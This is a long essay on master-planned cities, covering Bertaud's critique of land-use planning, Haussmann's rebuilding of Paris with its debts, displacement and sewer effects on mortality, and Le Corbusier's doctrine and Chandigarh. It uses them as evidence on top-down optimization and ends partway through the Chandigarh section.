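# Evidence from master-planned cities on the costs of optimizing society from the top down

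## What a master plan decides and how its results can be judged

The builders of a master-planned city work from a single plan settled before they begin. The plan sets the city's layout, and sometimes also what the buildings are for, how densely people live in them and how many people the city will hold. Since the 1850s governments have built or rebuilt cities this way to serve as capitals or showpieces or to relieve crowded older cities, and a few companies have tried it too. Many of the planners also meant to improve how people lived, so their cities are among the few large trials of the idea that a central authority can design the setting of many people's lives better than those people would themselves. The results of those trials, and how well cities test the idea, matter again now that people propose to have capable AI systems design rules and institutions.

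Top-down optimization means choosing, from one centre, the arrangement for many people that scores best on goals the centre has set. A planner who works this way picks a goal, then a measure of it, then the layout that does best on that measure. *The Formation of Urban Spatial Structures*, by the French urban planner Alain Bertaud (2014), works through the consequences of one case, in which Chinese housing officials planned this way from the 1950s to the mid-1980s. They wanted well-lit homes, which they defined as flats where at least one room got an hour of direct sun on the shortest day of the year. To meet this standard, they set blocks in south-facing rows separated by a distance of d = h · tan(α), where h is the height of the block and α is the sun's angle from the vertical at 11:30 that morning. For a block 15 metres high, this comes to about 30 metres in Beijing and about 16 in Guangzhou,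 which is much farther south.

Most blocks had five floors, the most that builders could put up without a lift, so the sunlight rule also determined population density. Bertaud estimates about 700 people per hectare in Beijing, based on assumptions about the size of flats and families. The density was the same in the middle of a metropolis as at the edge of a small town, and it was lower in Beijing than in the tropical south only because of latitude. In the United States, the same rule would make New York less dense than Houston. Bertaud checked site plans in three Chinese cities and found that builders had followed the rule closely, though farther from Beijing they placed blocks closer together than it allowed.

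Sunlight is desirable, but the officials had a measure for it and none for commuting time, so land close to jobs counted for no more than land far away. An hour of winter sun is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that can't be measured directly. Planners also fail by having no measure at all. In *Order without Design*, Bertaud (2018) complains that his colleagues call their aims "livable" or "resilient" but seldom tie these words to an indicator, which makes it impossible to find out later whether the plan worked.

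### Streets and plots

The term "master plan" is a poor guide to how much the planners decide. The US Department of Commerce's *A Standard City Planning Enabling Act* (1928), a model law for American states, included in the plan the general location of streets, parks, public buildings and utilities, as well as a zoning plan for the height, bulk and use of private buildings. The Scottish Government's *Planning Advice Note 83* notes that definitions vary, and applies the term to anything from a regional strategy to a small group of buildings.

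Bertaud distinguishes street plans from land-use plans, and much of the argument about particular cities depends on this distinction. A street plan fixes only public space, such as streets, parks and sewers, and leaves private plots to their owners. A land-use plan also fixes who lives on those plots, at what density, and what the plots are used for.

His case for designing streets centrally is economic. A main road has to run in a line across many people's land, so the government can't choose among competing sellers and has to buy compulsorily. Once the road exists, landowners along it gain as much as drivers do, and there is no practical way to charge them all for it. Nobody trades street space afterwards either, so no price rises when there is too little of it. Private plots do have prices, so when a warehouse site becomes worth more as offices, its owner has a reason to sell, even if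 no planner foresaw the change. Pierre L'Enfant, who laid out Washington in the 1790s, chose the streets and the sites of the main government buildings. He could not have predicted that K Street would fill with lobbyists, and his plan did not require him to.

Land-use rules can forbid the houses that residents want, as Bertaud found early in his career. In 1965 he took charge of building permits in Tlemcen, an Algerian city of about 80,000 people that still used the French building code. On his first day he found that the code required him to refuse about eight in ten applications for houses, mostly over windows and the distance between house and plot boundary. The applicants wanted a house around a courtyard that filled a small, expensive plot, with few windows on the street for privacy. The code called for something like a detached house in the suburbs of Paris. The people who wrote it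 lacked the applicants' local knowledge, which is practical knowledge of a place that is hard to write down. On the fourth day Bertaud asked the regional prefect for permission to use his own judgement, and got it. The account is his own recollection, in a book that argues for giving markets more room.

The distinction is a matter of degree. Bertaud puts Houston at the lightly planned end and Brasília at the other, and he accepts some control of private plots, since no one should be free to put a lead smelter beside a school. *The costs of Utopia* (Bertaud, 2017), which compares "utopian" cities with others, also acknowledges that regulations have affected the form of Paris and Washington. The scale measures how much planners decide, not how much force they use. Cutting a street through a standing neighbourhood takes people's homes, however free the remaining owners are afterwards.

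Georges-Eugène Haussmann, the official who rebuilt Paris from 1853, decided relatively little from the top down. He drove new avenues through the old city and left markets to settle most of what went on behind them. In Chandigarh, the Indian state capital that the architect Le Corbusier planned in the 1950s, regulations also set the use, plot size and building height for each block. Brasília, which Brazil's government built as its capital from 1956 to a plan by Lúcio Costa, went further. The state owned all the land, and its architects designed the whole city without regard to land prices. According to The Conversation's *Walt Disney's radical vision for a new kind of city*, EPCOT, the Florida city for 20,000 people that Disney proposed in 1966, would have put a single authority in charge of both designing and running the city. The Line goes furthest. The design that the Saudi sovereign wealth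 fund, PIF, announced in *Saudi Arabia's NEOM to deliver urban community-of-the-future at THE LINE* (2022) puts nine million people into one structure 170 kilometres long and 200 metres wide, which leaves hardly any separate plots for owners to decide about.

### Three tests

There is no agreed way to score a city. In the Market Urbanism essay *Are New Cities Necessary?*, Bertaud ranks cities by foreign visitors, by population and by *The Economist*'s livability index. Bangkok and Paris are in the top five for visitors, Tokyo and Delhi for population, and Vienna and Copenhagen for livability, but no city is in more than one top five. He concludes that cities, unlike smartphones, have no objective function, meaning a single quantity that a designer can try to maximise. Even if that conclusion is too strong, the rankings differ enough to justify judging a city by several separate tests.

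Durability is whether the planned form and institutions survive. Adaptability is whether uses, buildings and rules can change when needs change. Resident welfare is how people fare under the plan, in health, income, housing, travel time and their own judgement. It has to include the people the plan displaced or kept out, whom official tests can miss. The Scottish Government, for example, says the "ultimate test" of a masterplan is how it benefits the full range of people who use the place and choose to stay there, often over decades or generations. The time span is sensible, but the test leaves out a family that had to leave in the first year.

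Durability is the easiest of these to observe and probably the weakest as evidence. Street patterns nearly always survive, whether good or bad, so the survival of a planner's avenues is little evidence that they were in the right place. The streets around Wall Street date from the seventeenth century and those of the Marais district in Paris from the thirteenth, and in Market Urbanism's *Urban Planners Overregulate Private Lots but Neglect the Design and Regulation* (2024), Bertaud calls most city streets fossils. Owners in both districts have rebuilt the buildings many times, so very durable streets have coexisted with very adaptable plots.

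The tests give different results when the use of the plots is fixed too. Bertaud's figures for Mumbai's cotton mills illustrate this, though the mills were not the product of a master plan. At their peak in the 1930s, they employed more than 350,000 people on 280 hectares. As they closed after the Second World War, the city government and the unions stopped the owners from selling the land, hoping to keep the jobs, but the jobs disappeared anyway. For more than forty years a growing number of mills stood empty in the middle of a crowded city, which had to extend its roads and pipes further north to get around them. When some of the land was auctioned in 2009, it sold for over $2,200 a square metre. Hong Kong's planners, by contrast, let land change use and built transport to suit as manufacturing fell from 46 per cent of employment in 1980 to 3.4 per cent in 2010.

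Chandigarh is a harder case, because some people do gain from the freeze. In 2023 India's Supreme Court ruled that owners in the oldest part of the city may not divide a house into apartments. According to Bar and Bench, the judges faulted a lower court for ignoring the city's heritage value and the extra traffic when one dwelling becomes three. Verdictum's *SC Stresses Upon Balance Between Sustainable Development & Environmental Protection* reports that they also found that Costa's original plan for Brasília, the Plano Piloto, "still remains preserved", and wanted similar protection for Chandigarh. Chandigarh's planned form therefore survives partly because the law forbids the alternative. This is lock-in, where an arrangement persists because changing it has become too costly or is against the rules. Whether residents are better off depends on whom one counts. A public outcry had already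 led the authorities to repeal an earlier rule that allowed apartments, so a good many residents presumably approve of the ban. But a survey of the neighbourhood would miss the households that would have taken the second and third apartments, because they live somewhere else.

A master plan can be revised. The drafters of the 1928 American model law expected planning commissions to keep amending their plans as conditions changed. In *Let cities find their own order*, Bertaud (2026) wants planners to forecast where jobs and housing will go, but he objects to turning the forecast into a regulation, which locks in a guess for years.

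### Why the cases are hard to read

Famous planned cities are not a random sample of planned cities. Critics write about Brasília because it is extreme and admirers write about Paris because it is beautiful, but few people write about a moderately satisfactory new town. The political scientist James C. Scott made Brasília one of his main examples of high modernism, his name for planners' confidence that they could redesign social life on scientific lines. Selection also affects the measurements. When Bertaud compared how population was spread in three cities shaped by ideology and thirteen others, he took the thirteen from his own database of fifty, choosing flat sites, and he says plainly that such a selection cannot support a formal statistical test. Plans that collapse before anyone moves in, as EPCOT's did, leave no residents to survey. Counts that include obscure new towns along with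 the famous ones can correct for some of this bias.

When the state pays for a planned city's growth, the city's population shows that the money was enough to bring people in, but not that they preferred the design. In *Are New Cities Necessary?* Bertaud argues that the only designed cities to reach a significant size are capitals such as Canberra, Islamabad and Abuja. Civil servants had to live where the government gave them jobs, taxpayers covered the losses, and voluntary migrants followed to sell services to the civil servants. The claim is too broad, because private developers founded Irvine in California, which now has nearly 300,000 people, and The Woodlands near Houston, which has over 100,000. Bertaud makes an exception for satellite towns of existing metropolises, like the five around Seoul that he considers thriving, and the two American towns arguably fit it. His argument is more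 plausible if limited to planned cities far from any big city, which have grown large where a government was willing to pay.

A planned city is hard to judge both when it is new and when it is old. A new city needs roads and pipes before it has taxpayers, so it looks empty and financially ruinous for years even if it will eventually succeed. Bertaud says that results at the scale of a metropolis appear only after a long time. Hochwarth (2026) reports in *The Line wird immer kleiner* that The Line is at a standstill. This is evidence about whether anyone can finance and build such a city, but it tells us almost nothing about what living there would be like. When an old city has had 150 years of repairs, extensions and new laws, it is hard to say how much of what residents enjoy is due to the first planner.

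Results can also depend heavily on where the investigator draws the city's boundary. Brasília's satellite towns often lie more than 20 kilometres from the planned core. Suppose a core like this holds 200,000 people with an average income of 100, and the settlements around it hold 800,000 with an average of 30. Average income is 100 if the investigator counts only the core and 44 if the settlements are included, and both figures are correct. Housing standards can make averages mislead in the same way, even when no one lives far from the core. A legal minimum size for flats raises the average size of legal flats, partly because households that can't afford the minimum no longer live in them. Fuller, in *Housing Affordability*, summarises Bertaud's finding that minimum standards routinely shut the poorest residents out of the formal sector in this way.

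Judging a master plan also requires estimating what would have happened to the same people and the same money without it. In a poor country, a pleasant old city is often the wrong comparison. When Bertaud worked on a master plan for Port-au-Prince in 1974, the city had some 636,000 inhabitants and was growing by about 5 per cent a year, and the Haitian government and several United Nations experts wanted the growth to stop. The newcomers were moving into slums where conditions were terrible. Bertaud argued that they came because the countryside was worse, and that they were better placed than any expert to judge. For people in that position, a dull planned district with water and sewers may be a large improvement on what they would otherwise have had. But the money a government spends on a new capital could instead have paid for water and sewers in existing slums. Migration to a city, planned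 or unplanned, is not enough to show that the city works well, because a family's move shows only that it expected the new place to be better than the one it left, and in Haiti in 1974 even a slum could meet that standard.

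## Haussmann's Paris, 1853 to the present

In June 1853 Napoleon III, who had declared himself emperor six months earlier, made Georges-Eugène Haussmann prefect of the Seine, the official who ran Paris for the state. The emperor told him to bring air into the city, join up its districts and make it more beautiful. *Spéculation et société* (Faure 2004) traces this ambition to the 1740s, when officials began to worry about the state of the old centre, and finds that the centre still had almost no new streets by 1850. The city's population had meanwhile grown from 540,000 in 1801 to just over a million in 1846. Cholera killed 18,400 Parisians in 1832, and the official inquiry called urgently for new streets and squares in the centre.

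Doctors at the time blamed disease on foul air trapped between tall houses, so wide streets and sunlight became proxies for health. The rebuilding also had political and financial motives. Insurrections kept breaking out in the centre in the early 1830s, close to the seat of government, and Faure thinks it very likely that the city's leading residents feared infection as well as revolt. Property companies wanted central land because they expected it to be worth far more once a boulevard ran past it.

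### How the city cut a boulevard

The main obstacle was land. Faure's *The wrecker's pick* explains that for a long time the city could take only the ground the roadway would cover, while the owner kept the rest of the plot and the value the new street added to it. A law of April 1850 let the city buy out a whole area if permanent outside causes made it unhealthy. The city used this law at once to extend the Rue de Rivoli, before Haussmann arrived. But the law defined unhealthy housing only vaguely, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, vetoed some projects. A decree of March 1852 proved easier to use. When a new street cut through a building, the city could now take the whole building if the remainder was too small or awkwardly shaped for healthy housing.

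For each new street, the emperor and the prefect chose a route. The government declared the street to be of public utility, a court ordered the owners to give up their property, and a jury set the compensation. The city then demolished the houses, levelled the ground, laid sewers and water pipes, and paved the road. It sold the strips on either side to builders, at prices that reflected the new boulevard, and put the money towards the cost.

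The builders had to follow rules about the outside of their buildings. Until 1859, a regulation of 1783 limited the height of a house according to the width of its street, allowing about 17.5 metres on a street 9.75 metres wide. On the new boulevards, builders also had to use cut stone and line up their balconies and cornices with those next door. Owners arranged the interiors as they liked and chose their own tenants, so Paris had a street plan and strict façade rules but no land-use plan.

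Haussmann's engineers also brought in spring water by aqueduct and greatly extended the sewers. *Sewers' diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) reports that by 1885 two-thirds of the city's buildings had piped water, and the city had laid two-thirds of the sewers it would have in 1913. In 1860 the emperor annexed the inner suburbs, which roughly doubled the city's area, and the boundary has changed little since.

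### Owners against the prefect

Paccoud (2015), in *Planning law, power, and practice*, used three boxes of Interior Ministry files from 1853 to 1859 to check the claim, made in many accounts, that Haussmann could do what he liked with Paris. The files cover 115 cases, 93 of them from property owners, most of whom were trying to bypass Haussmann or complaining to his superior. The ministry would ask Haussmann for his side, so the files often contain both arguments.

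Some of the quarrels were about widening old streets. Under a law of 1807, a town could draw a new line for a street and forbid repairs to any house that stuck out beyond it. The house would decay, and its owner would eventually have to rebuild further back. Officials had largely stopped enforcing this law in the 1830s and 1840s, but Haussmann resumed enforcement. In 1854 he refused to let a Baron Martineau repair a cracked wall, because the house stood 2.6 metres beyond a line drawn in 1799. Another owner, on the boulevard de l'Hôpital, told the minister that he had widened the crack in his wall to prepare for repairs, not expecting a refusal.

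New streets caused worse fights because Haussmann went beyond the law. He refused building permits on land where he planned a street, even before the government had issued a decree. He argued that owners would otherwise use the months of official delay to build on the land and claim higher compensation. The owners answered that the 1807 law no longer covered new streets and that later laws required the city to expropriate and pay them first. Haussmann was right about the speculation, but owners under such a ban could neither improve their buildings nor sell them to the city until he acted.

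The ministers mostly supported Haussmann until 1856, then began to side with the owners. Paccoud attributes the change to the regime's need for the owners' votes. In the 1857 elections the opposition won only five seats nationwide, but all five were among Paris's ten. One case from 1856 concerned a house with twenty small working-class lodgings that stood 25 centimetres over the line. The ministry accepted that Haussmann was right in law but overruled him because a refusal would be "impolitic" when cheap lodgings were so scarce. In 1858 the minister told him that a street still under discussion was not grounds for refusing a permit. Haussmann also lost in the Council of State.

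The owners made the boulevards more expensive and kept more of the gains, but did not stop them from being built. Paccoud regards this as private interests capturing a public project, though one could also see it as a court protecting people from an official who was stretching the law. The files are mostly evidence about owners, because tenants wrote only about a tenth of the letters and the courts protected property, which tenants didn't have. The files after 1859 are lost, probably in the fire that destroyed the city hall in 1871, so there is much less evidence that the prefect was constrained in the second half of his tenure.

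### The cost and the debt

As expropriation became more expensive, Haussmann turned to private companies. A company bought out the owners, cleared the ground and handed over a finished street, and the city paid for it later. Companies that didn't want to wait could sell the city's promise to pay, known as a delegation bond, to the Crédit foncier, a mortgage bank. The bank then held a claim on the city's future revenue, so the city had in effect borrowed money without asking the national legislature to approve a loan. The bank had taken on 465 million francs of these bonds, according to *Les finances de la ville de Paris*, an 1871 article in the *Revue des Deux Mondes*.

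A legislative committee reviewing the accounts in 1870 found further irregularities in the works fund, the account Haussmann used to pay for his projects. In 1863 its managers had borrowed 10 million francs more than the law allowed, and the next year they got a similar sum from a private banker. They had also spent contractors' security deposits and used 18 million francs from a fund meant to hold down the price of bread in bad years. The committee put the city's debts at 1,108 million francs that ordinary revenue could service, plus 278 million that nobody had provided for. The total was about eight times the city's ordinary annual revenue of 172 million francs.

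Investors were not alarmed, and asked for 27 million bonds when the city offered 750,000 in 1869. The scandal was mainly about who had authorised the borrowing. Jules Ferry's open letter to the deputies examining a new city loan made it famous with its title, *Comptes fantastiques d'Haussmann* (1868), a pun on the play *Contes fantastiques d'Hoffmann*. Pinkney (1957) points out in *Money and Politics in the Rebuilding of Paris, 1860–1870* that Ferry's attack was neither original nor the most revealing of its time, but that people remembered it after they had forgotten the more careful studies. In April 1869 a new law gave the legislature control over the city's exceptional spending. The emperor dismissed Haussmann the following January, by which time he needed the support of Haussmann's liberal critics.

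The total cost depends on which works are counted. Faure puts the cost of roadworks between 1853 and 1870 at 1.43 billion francs (the English translation prints "1,430 billion", an uncorrected French decimal comma). The commercial blog 56Paris, in *Looking for some Haussmannian fun facts?*, credits Ferry with a figure of 2.5 billion for all work from 1851 to 1869, although his pamphlet was printed in 1868. The larger sum probably includes water, parks and public buildings as well as streets. Haussmann also left the boulevard Saint-Germain and the rue de Rennes, on the Left Bank, unfinished for his successors. In August 1871, after a war and a siege, the city still owed the Crédit foncier 313 million francs.

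### Who had to leave

Even the number of demolished houses is uncertain. The Connexion's *Haussmann's Paris was an enormous building site* gives some 24,000 between 1853 and 1870, while 56Paris gives about 20,000 demolished and 30,000 built. Neither is a scholarly count. The totals also don't show how many people lost their homes, since a house might hold one family or twenty, and they don't show whether those people could afford the new buildings.

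Evicted tenants had no right to a new home, and in the standard account most could not afford the new apartments. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Haussmann's Paris*, the apartments on the boulevards were only for the bourgeoisie, and the works pushed the working classes from the centre to the edge of the city. Friedrich Engels used "Haussmann" as a general name for cutting through working-class districts. According to Faure, developers competed for central plots because they could at last build there for rich tenants, and this competition drove up the price of land. In his view, expensive housing made the land expensive, rather than the reverse.

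Freemark, Bliss and Vale (2022), in *Housing Haussmann's Paris*, accept that the works displaced people but argue that they had other effects too. They draw on archival documents, nineteenth-century commentary, later scholarship and a spatial analysis centred on one site in the 13th arrondissement, on the south-eastern edge of the city. They argue that some projects were built on open land and that others left an area's social make-up largely unchanged. They also argue that the government partly wanted more, better and cheaper housing, or at least presented the works as serving that aim.

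That qualification matters because archives are better evidence of what officials wrote than of what they wanted. A site in the 13th arrondissement can refute the claim that the works always drove the poor out, but it is weak evidence about the centre, where Haussmann cut through old, densely built streets. A stable social mix also doesn't show that nobody was displaced. If fifty labourers' families are evicted from a street and fifty others move in, the street is as working-class as before, but fifty families have lost their homes. To settle the matter, a historian would have to trace evicted households between addresses. Until someone does that for a good sample, the safest reading is that the works displaced many poor tenants from the centre and had much less effect on the outskirts.

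It is also unclear how much of this would have happened without Haussmann. The sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in 1909 that the needs of the population explained the expropriations, not rulers or speculators. Faure objects that this reduces politicians and investors to mere instruments. The long delay before 1850 supports his objection, since people had complained about the centre for a century without getting their streets. The works needed a willing government, but evidently it did not have to be an emperor's, since the republicans who had attacked Haussmann continued his kind of project after 1870. The city borrowed another 786 million francs for major works between 1875 and 1914, and Faure finds that these works also changed who lived in many neighbourhoods.

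### Sewers and length of life

The best measurement of how the works affected residents comes from the sewers in the decades after Haussmann's dismissal. By law his sewers could take only liquid waste, because engineers doubted that enough water ran through them to carry solids. Households used pits or septic systems that workers had to empty, so residents lived close to their own sewage. In 1886 the city allowed landlords to connect their waste pipes directly to the sewer. About 100 of the city's 65,000 buildings had such a connection in 1885, and 68 per cent did by 1913.

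Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal used the unevenness of this change to estimate its effect. Paris had 80 neighbourhoods with fixed boundaries and a statistical office that counted nearly everything, which gave them 2,320 observations for the years 1885 to 1913. They measured life expectancy from age one, because many Parisians sent their newborns to wet nurses outside the city, so they could not calculate infant mortality. Their model was

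L(i,t) = α + β·S(i,t) + γ·R(i,t) + year(t) + neighbourhood(i) + ε

where L is life expectancy in neighbourhood i in year t, S is the share of buildings connected to the sewer, and R is average rent, which stands in for income. The year term removes anything that improved health across the whole city. The neighbourhood term removes permanent differences, such as the fact that the Champs-Élysées had always been healthier than Belleville.

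Without these controls, a 28-percentage-point higher share of connected buildings is associated with almost four more years of life. Most of that difference reflects wealth and general improvement over time. With all the controls, the same 28 points are associated with about one more year. This is still a large difference, roughly what one would expect from moving from an average neighbourhood to an affluent one.

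The estimate's one real weakness is that sewer connections rose steadily almost everywhere, so anything else that improved steadily in the same places could produce the same pattern. When Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal allowed each neighbourhood its own straight-line trend, the estimate stayed close to a year, but the margin of error widened to include zero. Other evidence makes sewers the likelier explanation. The effect is largest for children aged one to four and disappears after sixty, as expected if sewers prevented diarrhoea and similar infections. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection records among neighbourhoods 500 times, the average effect was zero.

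By 1895 the city had laid 85 per cent of the sewer length it would have in 1913, but only about 10 per cent of buildings were connected. Landlords decided whether to connect, and they had to refit the building and pay up to 60 francs a year for each pipe, when the average flat rented for 300. Landlords in rich districts could recover the money by raising rents. In poor districts tenants couldn't pay enough extra, and landlords mostly did nothing. The city made connection compulsory in 1894, but landlords fought the rule in court and in politics, and ten years later half the buildings were still unconnected. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal calculate that if the poor districts had reached their 1928 level of connection by 1900, people there would have lived three years longer. But they also estimate one extra year of life for every 28-percentage-point rise in connections, and at that rate the gain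 looks closer to two years.

This complicates Bertaud's case for planning streets but not plots. In Paris, the centrally planned sewers under the streets did little for health until the city also regulated drains inside private buildings. Waste from one house can infect the neighbours, and landlords had no reason to take that harm into account. A rule about drains is much narrower than a land-use plan, but it still governs private plots, and people probably died because the city adopted it late and enforced it weakly.

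It is harder to credit the boulevards themselves with better health. Bonnet, Meslé and colleagues, in *Paris* (2025), put life expectancy at age one in 1872, two years after Haussmann left office, at 43.5 years for boys and just under 45 for girls. At the end of the century, Parisian men still lived ten years less than the national average, and women eight. Around 1900, the neighbourhood of Saint-Merri, which borders Haussmann's boulevard de Sébastopol, had nearly 900 tuberculosis deaths per 100,000 people, about nine times the rate near the Champs-Élysées. The broad street had done little for people in the crowded rooms behind it, so street width was a poor proxy for health. But without earlier figures for each neighbourhood, nobody can say how much worse health in the centre would have been if the old streets had stayed.

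Parisians gained nearly 25 years of life expectancy between 1890 and 1950, and Bonnet and colleagues attribute 80 per cent of the gain to the decline of infectious disease. The decline in tuberculosis, which sewers don't prevent, contributed most and was fastest after the First World War. They list sanitation among the likely causes, along with vaccines, better food and rising incomes. They also think the city's register of unhealthy buildings may have helped by identifying dangerous houses. Faure is scornful of the statistics behind the register, because no department tracked how many tenants each house held, so a death rate for a single house meant very little.

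### The streets since 1870

The form Haussmann planned has survived an empire, a siege, a civil war and several republics. A century after Haussmann's dismissal, Barnes (1970) still credited him with the famous boulevards, nearly all the parks, the sewers and the water supply. This slightly overstates his role, since the Champs-Élysées is much older.

The buildings and businesses along the streets have changed more, without anyone having to redraw the streets. The city pulled down the iron market halls at Les Halles in the 1970s, about a century after they went up. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, developers built towers in several districts, including some in the 13th arrondissement that wealthy buyers did not want. In the north, the boulevards Barbès and Ornano, which Haussmann's administration cut through newly annexed land, now have halal butchers and shops selling African clothes. The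 Nation's *The Death of Working-Class Paris* (2020) describes the crossing at the Barbès metro station, where a discount store founded by a Tunisian immigrant after the Second World War was about to close. Across the road, a bar was selling €9 cocktails.

Few workers can now afford to live in Paris. The share of Parisians whom the census counts as working class fell from 35 per cent in 1999 to 26 per cent in the late 2010s, and by 2019 the average price of housing had passed €10,000 per square metre, after rising 66 per cent in a decade. Haussmann's boulevards can't by themselves explain that sudden rise, because they didn't change during the decade. The Nation cites more recent causes: foreign investors bought flats, the national government repealed the strict 1948 rent law in 1986, and owners moved homes onto Airbnb, some 30,000 of them by the estimate of the city's deputy mayor for housing.

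The plan helps explain why the new demand raised prices instead of adding homes. The city is full of solid six- and seven-storey buildings that few people want to knock down, and its boundary is still roughly where it was in 1860. About 2.2 million people live inside that boundary, and some ten million more live in the suburbs, where many people priced out of the city have moved. So the class composition of "Paris" depends partly on where Napoleon III drew the border, although later governments could have moved it.

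Haussmann only partly caused the divide between the rich west and the poor east. Wealthier families had begun moving west before 1853, and his works reinforced the trend by adding grand new districts there. In 1878 the average rent near the Champs-Élysées was 3,200 francs a year, compared with 179 in Charonne on the eastern edge. The gaps are much smaller today, at least among the districts for which the property firm Home Select gives median prices in 2026. It puts the 16th arrondissement, in the west, at €10,900 per square metre, and the 10th, once far more working-class, at €9,300. The comparison exaggerates the change because the old rents were per dwelling and the new prices are per square metre, but expensive housing has clearly spread well beyond the districts Haussmann built for the rich.

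City policy has worked in the opposite direction. Since 2001 the share of social housing has risen from 13 to nearly 24 per cent, and about 550,000 Parisians now live in it. To reach the national target of 25 per cent, the city expected to buy and convert existing flats and offices, which it can do without altering Haussmann's streets.

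## Le Corbusier's doctrine and Chandigarh, 1922 to the present

In 1925 the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier proposed demolishing a large part of central Paris, on the Right Bank, and building 18 identical skyscrapers there. Haussmann, by contrast, had cut avenues through the centre and left owners to fill the plots behind them. Le Corbusier's Plan Voisin, named after a car and aircraft maker who sponsored it, would have housed 78,000 people on 260 hectares, with buildings on only 12 per cent of the land. Vehicles would have had about a third of the open ground and pedestrians the rest. The city rejected the plan as too radical.

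In 1922 Le Corbusier exhibited the Ville Contemporaine, an imaginary city for three million people, and the Plan Voisin later applied its design to a real place. The imaginary city had sixty-storey towers in parkland around a transport hub with an airport on top, and workers lived in lower blocks further out. By 1930 he had lost faith that big business would build such a city. He reworked the idea as the Ville Radieuse, or Radiant City, with long glazed blocks raised on columns and a layout based on the human body. A plan like this needs a patron who can clear a site and overrule objectors, and as late as the 1940s he was courting Mussolini and the Vichy government in France. India, a democracy, eventually commissioned him to plan Chandigarh.

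### The Athens Charter

In 1933 CIAM, an international association of modernist architects, debated "the functional city" on a ship bound for Athens. Le Corbusier published the conclusions ten years later and wrongly presented them as unanimous. CIAM's *Charter of Athens* (1933) divides city life into four functions (dwelling, work, recreation and transport) and has the plan decide where each belongs. It calls for flats in tall blocks set far apart with open ground between them, a green belt between factories and homes, and separate routes for pedestrians and cars. It also calls for cities to demolish their slums and replace them with open space.

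The Charter calls for specialists to do the research behind the plan and for private interests to give way to those of the community. None of its numbered points gives residents a part in drawing up the plan. The Charter describes the people in congested districts as too poor to improve matters themselves.

Le Corbusier's commentary on these points, published in English as *The Athens Charter* (Le Corbusier 1973), is more specific. He wanted the authorities to forecast a city's population some fifty years ahead and fix the area it could cover, which together would determine its density. They should refuse a permit to any builder who couldn't show that every dwelling would get two hours of sun on the winter solstice, twice what Chinese housing officials later required. Main roads should cross at different levels so that through traffic never has to stop.

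The doctrine was therefore to maximise sunlight, open ground and traffic speed. Unlike the Chinese officials, CIAM also cared about commuting, and in the Charter it called for the shortest possible distance between home and work. But wide gaps between towers and green belts around factories lengthen that distance, and the Charter has no rule for deciding how much sunlight is worth ten more minutes of travel.

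The Charter says even less about money. Le Corbusier was angry that landlords could rent out rotten dwellings when butchers weren't allowed to sell rotten meat. The Charter demands fair rules for land but never explains how a family that can only afford a rotten dwelling would pay for a sunny one. It also states that the forces shaping cities change continually, which is hard to reconcile with a fifty-year forecast.

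Chandigarh and Brasília are the two large cities where governments tried much of this.

### A capital for Punjab

The partition of India in 1947 left Lahore, the capital of Punjab, in Pakistan. The Indian part of the province needed a new capital, and in March 1948 officials approved a site on farmland below the Himalayan foothills. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru wanted a town "unfettered by the traditions of the past".

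The American planner Albert Mayer and the Polish architect Matthew Nowicki drew the first plan for Chandigarh, a fan-shaped city of gently curving roads and large neighbourhood blocks. Nowicki died in a plane crash in 1950, and the government turned to Le Corbusier, who worked with his cousin Pierre Jeanneret and the British architects Maxwell Fry and Jane Drew. In 1951 Le Corbusier straightened Mayer's curves into a grid but kept the idea of the neighbourhood block. Sarin's *Urban Planning in the Third World* (1982) found that he settled the master plan in a few days.

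Each sector of the grid measures about 800 metres by 1,200 and was meant to meet a household's daily needs. Houses face away from the fast roads around the sector and towards schools, shops and a strip of parkland. There are seven types of road. V1 to V3 carry fast traffic between cities, across Chandigarh and around the sectors. V4 is a slower shopping street that runs through each sector and into the next, V5 and V6 lead to the houses, and V7 is a path through the parks. The government buildings form the "head" of the city, the main commercial centre its "heart" and the parks its "lungs".

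Chandigarh has very few of the towers Le Corbusier's doctrine is famous for. India was short of money, so the architects built in local brick and rough concrete. The first phase, Sectors 1 to 30, was a low-rise district of separate house plots for 150,000 people, according to the Indian Supreme Court's judgment in *Resident’s Welfare Association versus The Union Territory of Chandigarh* (Gavai, 2023). The second phase, Sectors 31 to 47, was to be much denser and bring the total population to half a million. The city is therefore a good test of separate zones, graded roads and a fixed plan, but hardly one of life in a tower surrounded by grass.

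### Laws to keep the plan in place

A 1952 law gave the government control over site sales and building rules. Rules made under it in 1960 forbade owners to divide a plot or a building. Another 1952 law, the Periphery Control Act, kept a belt of land around the city for farms and forest. The authorities later doubled its width. Le Corbusier wanted the belt to prevent suburbs and discourage speculation. It also surrounded the city with countryside, with the mountains behind.

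The social scientist Anu Sabhlok points out in Question of Cities' *The city and its discontents* that a ban on building outside the grid also raises the value of land within it. This suited the city's finances, because the government planned to pay for construction by selling plots. "Good urbanism makes money," Le Corbusier told the administrators. "Bad urbanism loses money." Rising land prices show that people want to live somewhere, but they are a flawed proxy for good planning because they also shut people out.

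The central government was the first to build on the green belt, with a 385-acre army base, followed by an air force station and a factory. In 1966 it split Punjab to create the state of Haryana. Chandigarh became the capital of both states and was itself made a union territory, run directly by the central government. Chandigarh kept only about 3 per cent of the belt. Punjab held 75 per cent and Haryana 22, and neither had much reason to leave its share empty to protect Chandigarh's view.

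Punjab and Haryana both built towns against the city's edge. Punjab continued Le Corbusier's grid into Mohali, while Haryana gave Panchkula a fan shape that recalls Mayer's rejected plan. Private builders then filled nearby villages such as Zirakpur with cheaper apartments. Sabhlok describes a region sorted by housing prices, with the very rich in Chandigarh, the upper middle class in Mohali and Panchkula, and most other people in flimsier buildings beyond. She blames the rigid master plan for part of this sprawl, though any successful city attracts suburbs. The plan and its laws ensured that most of the growth happened under other governments, where Chandigarh's planners had no say.

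Land law still pushes business out of Chandigarh. Commercial property in the city is leased for 99 years, and the administration itself says investors are going to Mohali and Panchkula because they can buy outright there, as the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported in *ਚੰਡੀਗੜ੍ਹ ਪ੍ਰਸ਼ਾਸਨ ਦਾ ਵੱਡਾ ਫੈਸਲਾ* (2026). The administration has asked the central government to let it sell freeholds.

### The people who built the city

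The government cleared 17 villages for the first phase. Some 30,000 labourers worked on the city in its first two years, and the plan provided no housing for them. Le Corbusier told a conference in Paris in 1953 how picturesque it was that whole families slept on the building site under rush mats held up by stakes.

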